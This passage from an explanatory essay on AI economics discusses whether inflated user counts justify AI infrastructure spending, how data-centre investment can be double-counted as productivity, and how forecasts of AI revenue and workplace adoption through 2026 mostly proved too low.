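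The feature could still be a good investment if it stops people from leaving for a rival. Suppose it keeps 50 million people who would otherwise have left, and each brings in $30 a year from advertising. That would add $1.5 billion a year, enough to turn the loss into a profit. The company could estimate the effect on retention with a long-running holdout group, but outsiders can't work it out from a user total.

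Allen considers the price and quantity of the tokens people consume important for judging whether spending on AI infrastructure is sustainable. He adds that a few uses, such as software engineering, might generate enough tokens to justify the spending. If he is right, the number of people who see AI summaries hardly matters to the investment case. A few million programmers who pay for large amounts of computing could matter more than a billion people who occasionally use a free assistant.

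Investment can also make it look as if AI is already raising productivity. The Economist cites Jason Furman of Harvard, who estimates that data centres and related capital spending accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. It also cites San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains close to zero, excluding the effect of such investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it. If someone cites rising usage to justify the construction, then cites the resulting GDP growth as proof that AI users are more productive, they are counting the same spending as both a cost and a benefit.

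### Forecasts that turned out too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI against 18 months of results and found that they had been too low, although inflated user counts might be expected to make them too high. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

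Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's annualised revenue that month was about $65 billion. Forecasters also underestimated AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, but thinks that may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

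The user counts may still have been unsound despite these results. An inflated count raises a forecast only if the forecaster uses it, and other mistakes can cancel out its effect. In the invented example at the start of this section, the forecaster who read adoption as 60% predicted a gain of 1.2%. Suppose AI then improves, so that the original 30% of workers save 40% of the time in their AI-assisted hours instead of 20%, while the other 30% still gain almost nothing. The true gain becomes 1.215%. A forecaster who had corrected the adoption figure but not the time saving would have predicted only about 0.6%.
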